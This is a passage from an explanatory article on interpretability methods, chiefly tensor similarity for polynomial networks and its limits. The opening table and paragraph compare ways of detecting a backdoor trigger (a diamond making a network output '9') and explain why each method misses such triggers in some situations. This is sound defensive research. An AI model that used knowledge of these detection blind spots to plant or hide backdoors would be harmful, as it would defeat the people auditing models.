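| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |
| Raw weights | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity, all outputs | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, output for "9" only | 0.43 |

Comparing outputs on images with the diamond gave the clearest signal, but only someone who already knew about the trigger could make that comparison. Tensor similarity detected a change without any images and linked it to the digit 9, but it needs a copy of the network from before the change, so it would not find a trigger in a single network of unknown origin. It also doesn't reveal what the trigger looks like.

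A score below 1 is also harder to interpret than a perfect score, because it averages over random inputs that may look nothing like real ones. In a small test, the correlation between tensor similarity and the similarity of actual outputs was above 0.9 for eight of nine kinds of input. It was 0.61 for the ninth, in which one of the four inputs was always −10, so many of the weights hardly affected the answer.

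The method covers only networks whose layers are polynomials. These include transformers with a modified form of attention, and the team applied it to a two-layer language model of this kind. The method does not cover GPT-2, Llama or other models with standard activation functions and attention.

### The same function computed by different steps

Even a perfect similarity score doesn't show that two networks work in the same way. A third network could compute x₁x₂ without ever multiplying x₁ by x₂ directly:

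(x₁ + x₂)² / 4 − (x₁ − x₂)² / 4 = x₁x₂

The second network has two hidden units, each of which squares a sum. On the input (3, 1), they contribute 4 and −1, which add up to 3. Its corrected table is the same as the first network's, so the similarity between the two networks is 1. But ablating the second network's second hidden unit changes the answer to 4, while ablating the first network's only hidden unit changes it to 0. Tensor similarity therefore measures fidelity over all inputs but doesn't show which of these two calculations a network performs.

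A proof that a circuit matches a network on every input does not show that it is the only circuit that does. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* describes a network that outputs x₂ by combining the values of six components with XOR. One component holds x₂. Two others hold x₁ and "x₁ XOR x₂", which also combine to give x₂. Either the first component alone or that pair together would pass as a perfect circuit.

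In deeper networks, tensor similarity can also be wrong in the opposite way, giving a low score to two networks that compute the same function. Correcting for every possible order of the inputs would take too much computation, so the fast algorithm corrects each layer separately. Suppose one network computes x₁x₂ and x₃x₄ and then multiplies the results, while another starts with x₁x₃ and x₂x₄. Both output x₁x₂x₃x₄, but the fast algorithm gives them a similarity of 0. A score of 1 still guarantees that two networks compute the same function, but a low score in a deep network may only mean that the steps come in a different order.

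Compact proofs are more sensitive to mechanism, because their shortcuts work only if the weights have suitable structure. But they still prove a statement about the model's answers, and two different explanations could both lead to short proofs with tight bounds.

The networks that add and take remainders show that outputs can mislead about which algorithm a network uses. Researchers had described two algorithms for this task, "clock" and "pizza". The clock algorithm multiplies wave-like representations of the two numbers, while the pizza algorithm averages them and then doubles their frequency. With a single frequency, the pizza algorithm's scores should shrink for certain pairs of numbers, which should make it easy to distinguish from the clock algorithm. But networks thought to use the pizza algorithm produced scores more like the clock algorithm's. Yip and colleagues explained that these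 networks do use the pizza algorithm, but add waves at twice the main frequencies, which compensate where the scores would otherwise shrink.
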